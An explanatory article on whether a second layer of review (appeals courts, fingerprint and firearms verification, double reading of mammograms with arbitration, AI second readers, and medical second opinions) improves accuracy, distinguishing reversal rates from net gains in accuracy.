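# Does reviewing the reviewer add accuracy? Evidence from courts, medicine, peer review and fact-checking

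## What reviewing a reviewer means and how its accuracy is measured

Reviewing a reviewer means having a second person or body check a judgment that someone has already made. Appeals courts review trial judges' decisions, and second radiologists reread mammograms that a colleague has already read. A journal editor does something similar when deciding how far to trust a referee's report, as does a magazine's fact-checker with a story that an editor has already passed. This takes skilled people's time on questions that already have an answer. The usual justification is that two layers of judgment should get more cases right than one, and sometimes they do. Institutions find it easiest to publish how often the second layer changes a decision, but that rate is a poor measure of whether the second layer improves accuracy.

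The first reviewer is whoever makes the initial judgment, such as a trial judge or a referee. The second layer is any person or body that checks that judgment and can change it or advise changing it.

### Three kinds of check

In a blinded second review, the second person judges the same material without seeing what the first concluded. Fingerprint laboratories call this blind verification. A second examiner compares the crime-scene mark with the suspect's print without knowing whether a colleague has declared a match. According to Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, some agencies use blind verification, but the verifier typically knows the first examiner's decision.

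A second judgment is quicker when the first is in view, because the second person can go straight to whatever the first one flagged. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) set up the same task with and without the first judgment in view. Participants searched for rare letter Es in noisy images that stood in for mammograms. In one experiment, the second inspector of each pair started from an unmarked image. In the other, the screen already showed marks that the first inspector had supposedly left.

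A meta-review judges a review rather than the thing reviewed. An editor can grade a referee's report for thoroughness without forming any view of the manuscript. Whether thorough or careless, a report can recommend the right decision or the wrong one. The grade affects accuracy only if people act on it, for instance by giving a poor report less weight.

Appeals courts mix these arrangements. The judges read the ruling under review, and on many questions they ask whether the trial judge made a legal mistake rather than how they would have decided the case themselves.

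### Catches, false overturns and the gain in accuracy

Take decisions that can only be right or wrong, and let e be the first reviewer's error rate. The catch rate, d, is the share of those errors that the second layer corrects. The false overturn rate, f, is the share of the first reviewer's correct decisions that the second layer wrongly changes. Out of all decisions, the second layer then puts right a share e·d and spoils a share (1 − e)·f. Accuracy rises by the difference:

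gain = e·d − (1 − e)·f

The reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the second layer changes, rightly or wrongly. It is the sum of the same two terms:

reversal rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Knowing a sum leaves the difference wide open. Suppose the first reviewer gets 100 decisions in 1,000 wrong, so that e = 10%. Here are three second layers, all with a reversal rate of 9.5%:

| Catch rate d | False overturn rate f | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Gain in accuracy |
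|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56% | 90 | 5 | +8.5 points |
| 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | +0.5 points |
| 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5 | 85.5 | −7.6 points |

In the bottom row, the second layer randomly chooses which decisions to overturn. Nine in ten of the first reviewer's decisions were right, so nine in ten of these reversals are mistakes. The excellent layer in the top row also reverses 9.5% of decisions, so the two cannot be told apart by reversal rate alone. The rate does cap the gain in accuracy, because changing 9.5% of decisions can add at most 9.5 percentage points.

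The formula also implies that the second layer helps only if d/f, the ratio of its catch rate to its false overturn rate, is greater than (1 − e)/e. This break-even ratio rises as the first reviewer gets more accurate. The catch rate must be more than nine times the false overturn rate if the first reviewer errs 10% of the time, and more than 99 times if the first reviewer errs 1% of the time.

Real counts are harder to interpret. When a question has more than two possible answers, the second layer can replace one wrong answer with another, which raises the reversal rate without improving accuracy. An appeals court can also remand a case, or send it back for a new decision, without necessarily saying that the outcome was wrong. If the lower court then reaches the same result, a count of reversals may include a case whose outcome didn't change.

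If a second reviewer's decision always replaces the first, the final error rate is the second reviewer's own, so a second reviewer of equal skill adds no accuracy. Suppose both reviewers err 10% of the time, and the second judges every case blind and independently of the first. The second reviewer corrects 90% of the first's errors (the catch rate) but also overturns 10% of the correct decisions (the false overturn rate). This changes 18% of all decisions, with half of the changes fixing errors and the other half introducing them. A gain has to come from a better second reviewer or from a way of handling disagreement that does more than prefer the later answer.

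### Where the right answer comes from

Reversals are easy to count, but telling whether each one corrected an error or overturned a correct decision requires later or outside knowledge of the right answer, against which both layers of review can be scored. Cancer screening has a fairly good source of this knowledge, because a missed tumour usually becomes apparent in time. The right answer about a scientific paper's worth may never be known.

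Ulery and colleagues knew which pairs of fingerprints came from the same finger, so they could check examiners' decisions for errors. About seven months after a first test, they gave 72 examiners some of the same pairs again without telling them. The retest included 226 pairs that an examiner had wrongly excluded, meaning the examiner had said that two prints from the same finger came from different ones. The examiners did not repeat 70% of these wrong exclusions, but they also wrongly excluded 24 of 792 matching pairs that they had not wrongly excluded the first time. After correcting for the mix of cases in the two tests, Ulery and colleagues found no significant net change in the rate of wrong exclusions.

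When there is no answer key, people tend to use agreement instead, and the choice can matter a great deal. In 2023 Collaborative Testing Services, a company that runs proficiency tests for forensic examiners, asked firearms examiners whether four bullets had come from a particular gun. None had. One bullet was an easy case, but on the other three, 19% of the answers were false matches and nearly half were "inconclusive". *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that the company accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer. By that standard, about four in five answers on those three bullets were right. If only "different gun" counts as right, the figure is about one in three. Neither standard is perfect, since some test sets carried marks so poor that an honest examiner might well have answered "inconclusive".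 But a second layer of review cannot catch an error that most colleagues make if it judges answers by what most colleagues would say.

### Deference and noise

Deference means that the second layer goes along with the first because of the first's verdict, rank or legal standing, not because of the evidence. If a second layer withholds half of the objections it would otherwise have raised, regardless of their merit, d and f both fall by half, and so do the reversal rate and the gain. The excellent checker's gain in the table drops from 8.5 points to 4.25, and the lottery does half as much damage. This indiscriminate kind of deference moves the effect of any check, good or bad, towards zero, but never makes a useful check harmful.

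Cymek's experiment with visible marks showed part of this. The marks came from a script that imitated a very reliable partner. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. They also raised fewer false alarms, so f fell. Cymek found no difference in how many targets the two groups detected after the script stopped marking them, but with about twenty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss.

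The only field study of verification in firearms work is *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*. Scurich and Albright report that the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The gap was wider when the first examiner had the higher professional status, which looks a lot like deference. They conclude that laboratories should abandon non-blind verification because it reinforces errors and gives a false impression of independent support. The concern about false independence seems right whatever the numbers are. But showing that non-blind verification reinforces errors requires knowing the correct answers, and the study used real cases in which nobody knew them. The extra disagreements under blind verification could have been caught errors, correct conclusions wrongly overturned,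 or some of each.

Noise is variation between reviewers, or within one reviewer, that is unrelated to the merits of the case. Even specialists' decisions contain a lot of it. In the fingerprint retest, examiners repeated only 89% of their own correct identifications, and they changed most of the others to "inconclusive".

To see what noise does, suppose that the second layer slips at random on 5% of cases and issues the opposite of the decision it would otherwise have reached. For the middling checker in the table, with a catch rate of 50%, the slips leave d where it was, because they lose as many catches as they add. But f rises from 5% to 9.5%, and a gain of half a point becomes a loss of about three and a half. The excellent checker loses some catches as well, and its gain shrinks from 8.5 points to 3.6. Most first decisions are right, so most random slips land on right ones. (A checker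 who catches fewer than half of all errors will pick up a few more by accident, but when the first reviewer is usually right and f is low, the spoiled decisions far outnumber them.)

### Errors that two reviewers share

If two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers and their misses are independent, 4% of cancers are missed by both (20% of 20%). If they miss the same cancers, 20% are missed by both, and the second reading adds nothing. Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is m² + r·m(1 − m), where m is each reader's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 12%.

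People who defend double checking usually have independent checks in mind. Cymek gives the standard calculation, in which an inspector who finds 70% of faults and an equally good, fully independent colleague together find 91%. Results in the blind version of the letter search were close to what independence predicts. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Within the pairs, the two inspectors individually found 50% and 46%, which would give about 73% together if they were independent. Every target had been spotted by several participants, so none was impossible to find.

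Fingerprint examiners' misses overlap more than they would by chance. The retested examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared in the first test. If a second examiner's misses were independent, about 0.8% of matching pairs would get past both. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a blind second examiner would repeat 19% of the first one's misses, so 1.7% of pairs would be missed twice. If the same examiner looked again, the figure would be 2.7%. A second examiner who disagrees has only flagged the error, which counts towards the catch rate only if someone then resolves the disagreement correctly.

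When two reviewers disagree, a third can break the tie. The classical result on larger groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, and assumes that each member of the group is more likely to be right than wrong, that all are equally likely to be right, and that whether one is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three and 94.2% of the time in a group of five.

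This also explains how arbitration, in which a further reviewer or a discussion settles a disagreement between two reviewers, can improve accuracy. Suppose two such reviewers judge each case, and a third of the same quality decides only when they differ. The first two agree on the right answer in 64% of cases and on the wrong one in 4%. The arbitrator gets 80% of the remaining 32% right, which brings the total accuracy to 89.6%. A three-person vote would be exactly as accurate, but with arbitration most cases need only two people. An equally skilled arbitrator improves accuracy because the final decision draws on all the opinions, not just the last one.

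The jury theorem depends on the assumption that reviewers judge independently. Keeping them apart does not guarantee this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, because people who never speak to each other can still rely on the same misleading witness report or share a blind spot from their training. One possible repair is to assume independence only among cases with the same evidence and circumstances, but then the theorem's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, fails in some cases. When the circumstances are misleading, most people are more likely to be wrong, so adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

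The more alike the reviewers are, the sooner the benefit runs out. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates each reviewer's temporary noise from lasting biases. A panel of k members whose biases have a correlation of ρ removes bias only as well as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent members would. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve members remove bias only as well as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging reduces their noise to 0.29 of one member's, so the panel's verdicts are steadier than one person's but almost as biased.

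Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, work out the corresponding limit for majority votes and measure the correlations on 28 language models, which judged such things as whether a computer program was correct. In their model, each vote depends on an underlying score, part of which all voters share. Scores from different model families had an average correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, if each voter is right 80% of the time, their formula implies that even an infinitely large jury is wrong about 14% of the time, against 20% for one voter. Repeated answers from the same model had a typical correlation close to 1, so asking it again was nearly worthless. These results come from language models on four benchmarks, and the 14% is not an estimate for human panels, but any positive correlation of this kind leaves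 some error that extra voters cannot remove.

### One approval or two

Many second reviewers see only one kind of decision. A bank's credit committee, for example, may see the loans that a branch manager wants to approve but never the ones the manager turned down. Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed such structures in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In what they call a hierarchy, two reviewers must both approve a project, one after the other. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve it, so a project that one turns down can still go to the other.

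Suppose each reviewer passes good projects 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, independently. Requiring both approvals passes 64% of the good projects and 4% of the bad. Accepting either passes 96% and 36%. Which rule makes fewer mistakes depends on what comes through the door:

| Rule | Errors if 10% of projects are good | Errors if 50% are good | Errors if 90% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
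| One reviewer | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 7.2% | 20% | 32.8% |
| Either may approve | 32.8% | 20% | 7.2% |

In the middle column, adding a second reviewer doesn't change accuracy but trades one kind of mistake for the other. That can still be worthwhile if passing a bad project does far more harm than losing a good one. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats the number of approvals required as a choice that depends on such errors and on the cost of each evaluation. Shared errors weaken both rules. If the two reviewers always make the same mistakes, either rule passes 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, just as a single reviewer would.

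When the number of places is fixed, adding a more accurate second test can also make selection worse. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022), in *Dynamic screening*, imagine a health service that treats the 5% of a population at highest risk of an infection, using a noisy test to find them. The service then adds a second test that is 20% more accurate. It sends the top 10% on the first test to the second, and treats the better-scoring half. The average risk of the people treated, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls slightly, from about 0.925 with the first test alone to 0.922. This happens because the service lowers the bar on the first test to give the second a pool to choose from, then ignores the first scores. A service that weighed both scores together could always do at least as well as with the first test alone. Lagziel and Lehrer also show that the effect reverses when most candidates get a place, and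 that a very long series of stages selects almost perfectly.

### Which cases reach the second layer

The second layer often sees cases that are not typical of the first reviewer's work, unlike in most of the examples so far. The distortion this causes is called a selection effect.

Suppose a trial court makes 1,000 rulings and gets 100 wrong. The losing parties appeal 60 of the wrong rulings and 90 of the right ones, and the appeals court reverses 45 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. The reversal rate is 36%, although the trial court's error rate is only 10%. The appeals court corrects three-quarters of the errors it sees but only 45% of all the trial court's errors, because 40 were never appealed. On balance, appeals reduce the number of wrong rulings by 36, which raises accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. If the filing fee then falls, losers might appeal 450 of the right rulings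 and the same 60 wrong ones. Appeals judges who reverse the same share of each as before would reverse 45 wrong rulings and 45 right ones. The reversal rate would halve to about 18% and the gain in accuracy would fall to zero, even though the judges in both courts were performing as well as before.

Medical second opinions have the same problem. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* reports that, across many studies, they led to a new diagnosis in 2% to 60% of patients. Patients mostly ask for a second opinion when the first doctor found no explanation or the treatment is not working, so those percentages measure how often the diagnosis changed among people with a reason to doubt it.

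This kind of selection makes accuracy harder to measure, but it can make the second layer more useful. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that litigants often know when a court has erred, and that appeals use this knowledge cheaply because the higher court hears only the cases they bring. In the invented example, 40% of the appealed rulings were wrong before the fee fell. Among those cases, the catch rate has to be only above 1.5 times the false overturn rate for the court to correct more errors than it introduces, while a court that reviewed every ruling would need a ratio above nine. Appeals judges could also treat the appeal itself as a sign of error, but Shavell assumed that they would look only at what happened at trial. He defended that assumption against criticism from Edward Schwartz in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996).

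## Breast screening: a second reader and an arbitrator

In much of Europe, every screening mammogram goes to a second reader, so this step avoids the case selection that complicates appeals. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening every three years. Two readers each look at a woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They may be radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers, and each must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes arbitration at 46 English centres. At 13 of them a third reader decided, and at the other 33 a group of two or more readers reached a consensus. Some centres also arbitrated recalls on which both readers agreed, to limit the number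 of recalls.

### Biopsies and later cancers as an answer key

A recalled woman has more imaging and, if doctors still suspect something, a biopsy, which shows whether she has cancer. It takes longer to find out whether a woman the readers cleared has cancer. A cancer found before her next scheduled screen is called an interval cancer, and researchers usually count it against the readers. That standard is harsh, because only an estimated 20–30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the earlier mammogram, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

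Three measures come from this answer key. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer.

Measured sensitivity depends heavily on how long researchers follow the women after screening. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, followed 45,602 women from two London centres for 39 months. Two human readers and an arbitrating pair caught 68% of the cancers found at the screen or before the next one. The figure falls to 48% when cancers found at the next screen, three years later, are included. Both figures come from the same readings, and some of the later cancers may not have existed at the time.

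The records used to judge readers' decisions also have gaps. When an arbitrator overrules a reader who wanted to recall a woman, she has no biopsy, so a cancer that the reader correctly flagged is recorded only if it is found later. A biopsy can also confirm that a growth is cancer without showing whether it would ever have caused harm. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it counts as a success in every figure below.

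### What the second reader adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) is the largest English study of the second reader's contribution. It used a year of routine records on 805,206 women from 33 centres to work out whom the programme would have recalled at each stage.

| Stage | Women recalled | Share of all women |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 38,295 | 4.76% |
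| Either reader | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| After arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

The second readers flagged 11,562 women whom the first readers had cleared. Arbitrators then cleared 16,994 women, about a third of those either reader had flagged, so the full process recalled 5,432 fewer women than the first readers alone would have. Screening found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had spotted.

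The 627 is a gross figure, though, because arbitrators must have cleared some women with cancer whom first readers had flagged. Single reading would have found those cancers. The comparison also assumes that first readers would make the same decisions if there were no second reader.

Cooper and colleagues used a larger set of records from the same research project, with 1,119,191 women, and followed them for interval cancers. First readers flagged 8,783 of the 9,656 cancers that screening found, and another 2,204 women had interval cancers within three years. The second reader and the arbitrator therefore caught 873 of the about 3,077 cancers that the first reader had missed, a catch rate of roughly 28%. If the readers had missed cancers independently, only about 5 or 6% of the cancers would have gone undetected, but 19% did. Much of this overlap in misses is probably due to the images, since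 no one could have seen most interval cancers.

Some of the benefit comes from who reads second. Second readers flagged 9,343 of the 9,656 cancers, 560 more than first readers did, while recalling fewer women. Cooper and colleagues suspect that more senior people tend to take the second reading. On these numbers, a single reading by whoever normally reads second would have found nearly two-thirds of the 873 extra cancers without any first reader at all. Many of the second readers could see the first decision, which may have helped them, but even among those who could not, the share is 55%. (If second readers often sit on the consensus panel, their own finds may also have had a better chance of surviving it.)

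The cancers that only the second reader found were milder on average. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that 30.5% were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct, compared with 22.0% of the rest. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm for the rest, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. This is expected, because a cancer that one expert misses and another catches is likely to be subtle. Doctors disagree about how valuable it is to find such cancers. Screening exists to find small cancers, but these are also the most likely to be overdiagnosed.

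For many years, Dutch breast screening had no arbitrator. If either radiologist wanted a woman recalled, she went to hospital, a rule that Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy. Between July 2013 and January 2015, 13 radiologists in the south of the Netherlands read 99,013 mammograms under this rule, with the second reader blind to the first decision. First readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reading raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and raised recalls of women without cancer from 2,312 to 2,842.

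This second reader corrected 82 misses but spoiled 530 correct decisions, which counts as a loss under the formula for the gain in accuracy because the formula weighs every error equally. Nobody running a screening programme does that. Leaving overdiagnosis aside, the second reading is worth having if missing a cancer is more than about six and a half times as bad as a needless recall, and almost everyone seems to think it is. A needless recall is often fairly mild. Three-quarters of the women whom only the second reader recalled had a low-suspicion finding that called for another look, and in the Netherlands nearly 70% of women recalled for such findings need only imaging.

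### What the arbitrator takes away

According to a guideline document from the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer (ECIBC), recalling every woman whom either reader flags inevitably lowers specificity, and arbitration is meant to limit that loss. An earlier Dutch study examined how many cancers arbitration would miss. After 84,927 mammograms had been double-read, a third radiologist reviewed the disagreements and decided which women to recall. The programme had actually recalled all of these women, so the researchers knew which of those the third radiologist would have dismissed had cancer, information that English records lack.

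When the first two readers had worked blind, arbitration would have cut recalls from 3.4% to 2.2% of women and raised the positive predictive value from 22.3% to 31.2%. It would also have cut sensitivity from 83.2% to 76.0%, a statistically significant drop. Cancers found per 1,000 women would have fallen from 7.5 to 6.8, which was not statistically significant, although both drops reflect the same missed cancers. The researchers concluded that arbitration was undesirable after blinded reading.

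Their percentages imply that arbitration would have spared roughly 480 women a needless recall and missed about 30 cancers, or 16 needless recalls avoided for each cancer missed. In the later study, the Dutch second reader caused about six and a half needless recalls for each extra cancer found. A programme willing to accept ten needless recalls to find one more cancer should therefore want both the second reader and the arbitrator. The second reader added 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women and the arbitrator would have removed 0.7, so two readers and an arbitrator would have found about as many cancers as one reader, with fewer needless recalls. The two studies covered different years in the same region, so this is only a rough comparison.

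It's also possible that the third radiologist was too quick to dismiss. No woman's care depended on these decisions, and people may be more cautious when it does. Warren and colleagues found signs that arbitration is inconsistent. They asked pairs of readers to arbitrate old cases again, including those of 352 women whose cancers the clinics had found at the time. The new pairs cleared 26 of these women. Another 51 women had cancers that were found later. At least one of the original readers had flagged something in each case, but either the original arbitrators had cleared the woman or follow-up tests had found nothing. The new pairs recalled 21 of these 51 women.

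English programmes may miss fewer cancers through arbitration because their readers flag more women who don't have cancer. Before arbitration, English readers between them flagged 6.2% of women, and about one in seven of those had a cancer that screening later confirmed. Dutch readers flagged little more than half that share, and more than one in five of those women had cancer, so dismissing a flagged case was more likely to miss one. Studies of arbitration have accordingly reached different results. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004) warned in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* that a panel could dismiss malignant lesions. But Nuala Healy and colleagues found that consensus review reduced recalls without affecting detection, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*

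A programme can also arbitrate only some disagreements. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues (2015) tested this on the Dutch cases in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*. BI-RADS is the standard scale for grading mammograms, and in Dutch screening a 0 means a low-suspicion finding that needs more imaging. Sending only disagreements over these findings to a third reader lowered recalls without lowering detection or sensitivity. A highly suspicious finding is a good reason to recall a woman even if only one reader sees it.

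### When the second reader can see the first decision

Radiologists have worried for decades that one reader's mistake may carry over to the next, which M. J. Smith called "alliterative error" in a 1967 monograph. English screening software can guard against this by showing the second reader only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. Cooper and colleagues compared 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision with 736,701 whose second reader could.

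Second readers tended to copy the first reader's decisions to recall women, but not decisions to clear them. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screen, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time with the decision in view and 69.8% of the time without it. When the first reader cleared her, the second reader recalled her anyway in 2.32% of cases with the decision in view and 2.33% without it. Second readers who could see the decision were therefore probably not just keener to recall women in general, because they would then have recalled more of the cleared women too.

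At most centres two votes for recall send the woman straight to further tests. A second reader who goes along with a doubtful recall therefore takes it out of the arbitrator's hands, and a false alarm that arbitration might have stopped goes through. The final results fit this account, at least at first glance:

| | Second reader blind | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled by first reader | 5.09% | 5.35% |
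| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Women with cancer found | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Specificity | 96.9% | 96.7% |

The differences in cancer detection and sensitivity were well within what chance could produce. The differences in recalls, predictive value and specificity were not, but centres had not been randomly assigned to a method. Fourteen centres almost always used blinding, 23 almost never did, and six used a mix. The first readers' results, in the top row of the table, cast doubt on blinding as the cause of the better results. First readers have no earlier decision to see, yet they too recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind. That gap is slightly larger than the one that remained after arbitration. First readers' predictive value was also higher where the second reader was blind,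 with screening confirming cancer in 15.8% of the women they recalled, compared with 14.5% where the decision was visible. That difference is proportionally as large as the final one.

Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding but acknowledge this problem. They suggest that first readers might behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision, or that the centres might differ in staff or patients. Recalls were also lower under blinding at the six mixed centres, which counts against the second explanation, although readers there chose when to use blinding. There is good evidence that visible decisions cause copying, but only weak evidence that copying explains the gap between 22.1% and 20.6%.

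The Dutch comparison had a better design. From July 2009 to July 2011, one screening region switched between blinded and open reading every month, so the two methods shared the same setting. Cooper and colleagues report that sensitivity was 83.1% with blinding and 75.5% without, and that blinding reduced interval cancers from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 women. Blinding also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) report in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred at non-blinded or blinded* that it increased ultrasound-guided needle biopsies from 6.0 to 7.5 per 1,000 screens.

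Readers disagreed far more often under blinding. In the 84,927 screens of the arbitration study, which came from the same comparison, disagreements accounted for 57.2% of recalls with blinding (830 of 1,452) and 29.1% without (346 of 1,188). The two groups were about the same size. If first readers recalled women equally often in both, then about 220 of the 484 fewer disagreements without blinding came from second readers going along with a first reader's recall. The other 264 came from second readers not adding recalls they would have made under blinding. Because the Dutch recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, only those 264 missing recalls could change what happened to a woman, and some of the women affected must have had cancer.

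So Dutch second readers seem to have deferred to a colleague's all-clear, while English ones did not. One possible reason is that an English reader who disagrees with an all-clear sends the case to an arbitrator, whereas a Dutch reader who disagreed was sending the woman to hospital on their judgment alone, knowing that a colleague had cleared her. None of the studies tested this explanation.

Together, the two Dutch results suggest that blinding may improve screening a good deal, and seems to have little drawback, if an arbitrator settles disagreements between the readers. Blinded reading with arbitration would have reached a sensitivity of 76.0% with 2.2% of women recalled. Open reading without arbitration had the same sensitivity, but 2.8% of women were recalled.

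Blinding is a weaker safeguard when the second reader can lift it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covers 83,265 examinations in north-east Scotland, where second readers start out blind but can choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more when the first reader was more experienced than they were, and less when the first reader was less experienced. Skill alone would not produce this pattern, since experience ought to raise agreement whether a person reads first or second. Pairs that agreed more sent fewer cases to the arbitrator, and de Vries and colleagues found no link between agreement and cancer detection. But they had only 11 readers, some pairs had shared little more than a hundred cases, and the data did not include interval cancers, so they could easily have overlooked a real effect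 on missed cancers.

### Software in the second reader's place

Trials of artificial intelligence (AI) offer another way to measure what a second human reader adds, by removing that reader. The only large randomized trial with results on interval cancers, conducted in Sweden, assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or double reading (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. This nearly halved the number of readings, from 109,692 to 61,248, as ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast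 cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports.

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly rules out the 20% increase that the trial was designed to exclude. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer found afterwards. The groups were randomly formed and equal in size, so they should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early might save lives or might be overdiagnosis, and sensitivity rises in either case.

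For about nine in ten women, one radiologist with software did at least roughly as well as two without it. The second radiologist may still have improved accuracy, because the trial had no group with one radiologist and no software, so it cannot separate the effect of losing the second reader from the help the software gave the first. The trial also kept two radiologists for the examinations with the highest scores, where a second reader has the most cancers to find. ecancer quotes Gommers as saying that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

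Warren and colleagues tested replacing the second human reader with Google's AI system, using old cases from the two London centres. They kept the first reader's original decision and had 22 people arbitrate the disagreements in pairs. The final results were nearly the same as with two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it.

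The software had looked much better before arbitration. One human and the AI system together flagged 32% of the women who later had interval cancers, while two humans flagged 15%. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. The arbitrators had overruled 93 of the AI system's correct recalls, mostly of cancers that the clinics had not found at the time, but also 2,307 of its false alarms, so they were right about 25 times for each time they were wrong. Some of the 93 were arguably not mistakes, because the software had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known. The arbitrators could see that its reason for the recall was bad, even though the woman did have cancer.

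A second reader's extra finds improve detection only if the arbitrator accepts them, and a simulation may not capture this. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of the software on 115,973 mammograms and reported 17.7% more cancers detected when it simulated replacing the second reader. When real people arbitrated, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 7.6 without it, which is no clear gain. The replacement halved the ordinary readings of the examinations that the software could handle, but it raised the share of women whose cases needed arbitration from 3.9% to 9.4% at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other.

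A much larger test, the EDITH trial, began in England in November 2026. It is to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that the trial is testing, at 30 sites, whether software can replace the human second reader. Because English women are screened every three years, a full count of interval cancers will take up to three years after the last participant's mammogram.

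## Pathology and referral medicine: second opinions on a diagnosis

Outside screening programmes, doctors or patients usually seek a second opinion because they doubt the first. Another doctor then examines the patient or reviews the existing scans and tissue samples. Researchers who study these consultations mostly report the share of patients whose diagnosis changed (the reversal rate), and few determine which doctor was right.

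### Changed diagnoses at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic is an American medical centre to which other doctors refer puzzling cases. In a well-known study, *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, Van Such and colleagues (2017) compared the referral and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care practices had sent there in 2009 and 2010. The two diagnoses were the same for 12% of patients. For 66%, the final diagnosis was a better-defined version of the first, and for 21% it was distinctly different. A Mayo Clinic press release presented these figures as a measure of diagnostic error, as did The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says*.

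But primary care practices often refer patients because they don't know what is wrong. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, the Mayo group that saw these patients specialises in uncertain diagnoses. A family doctor who writes down a best guess and sends the patient to a specialist has arguably done the right thing, even if the guess is wrong. The specialists also had more information, since they saw the illness later and could order more tests. Patients whose diagnosis changed had significantly higher costs in the first 30 days, perhaps because their cases took more investigation. Given the same test results, the first doctor might have reached the same diagnosis.

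The researchers included every patient referred by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and an equal number chosen at random from those referred by physicians. The type of referrer made no significant difference. James Naessens, who led the team, was also concerned about patients whom primary care never refers. The 21% figure comes only from referred patients, so it can't be used as the error rate for the others.

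The rates look quite different when patients request the second opinion themselves. In a national American programme of this kind, experts confirmed 57% of diagnoses, clarified 17% and changed 15%, according to the review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*. More than 40% of participants had a change in diagnosis or treatment. It isn't clear how often the second opinions were correct, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety.

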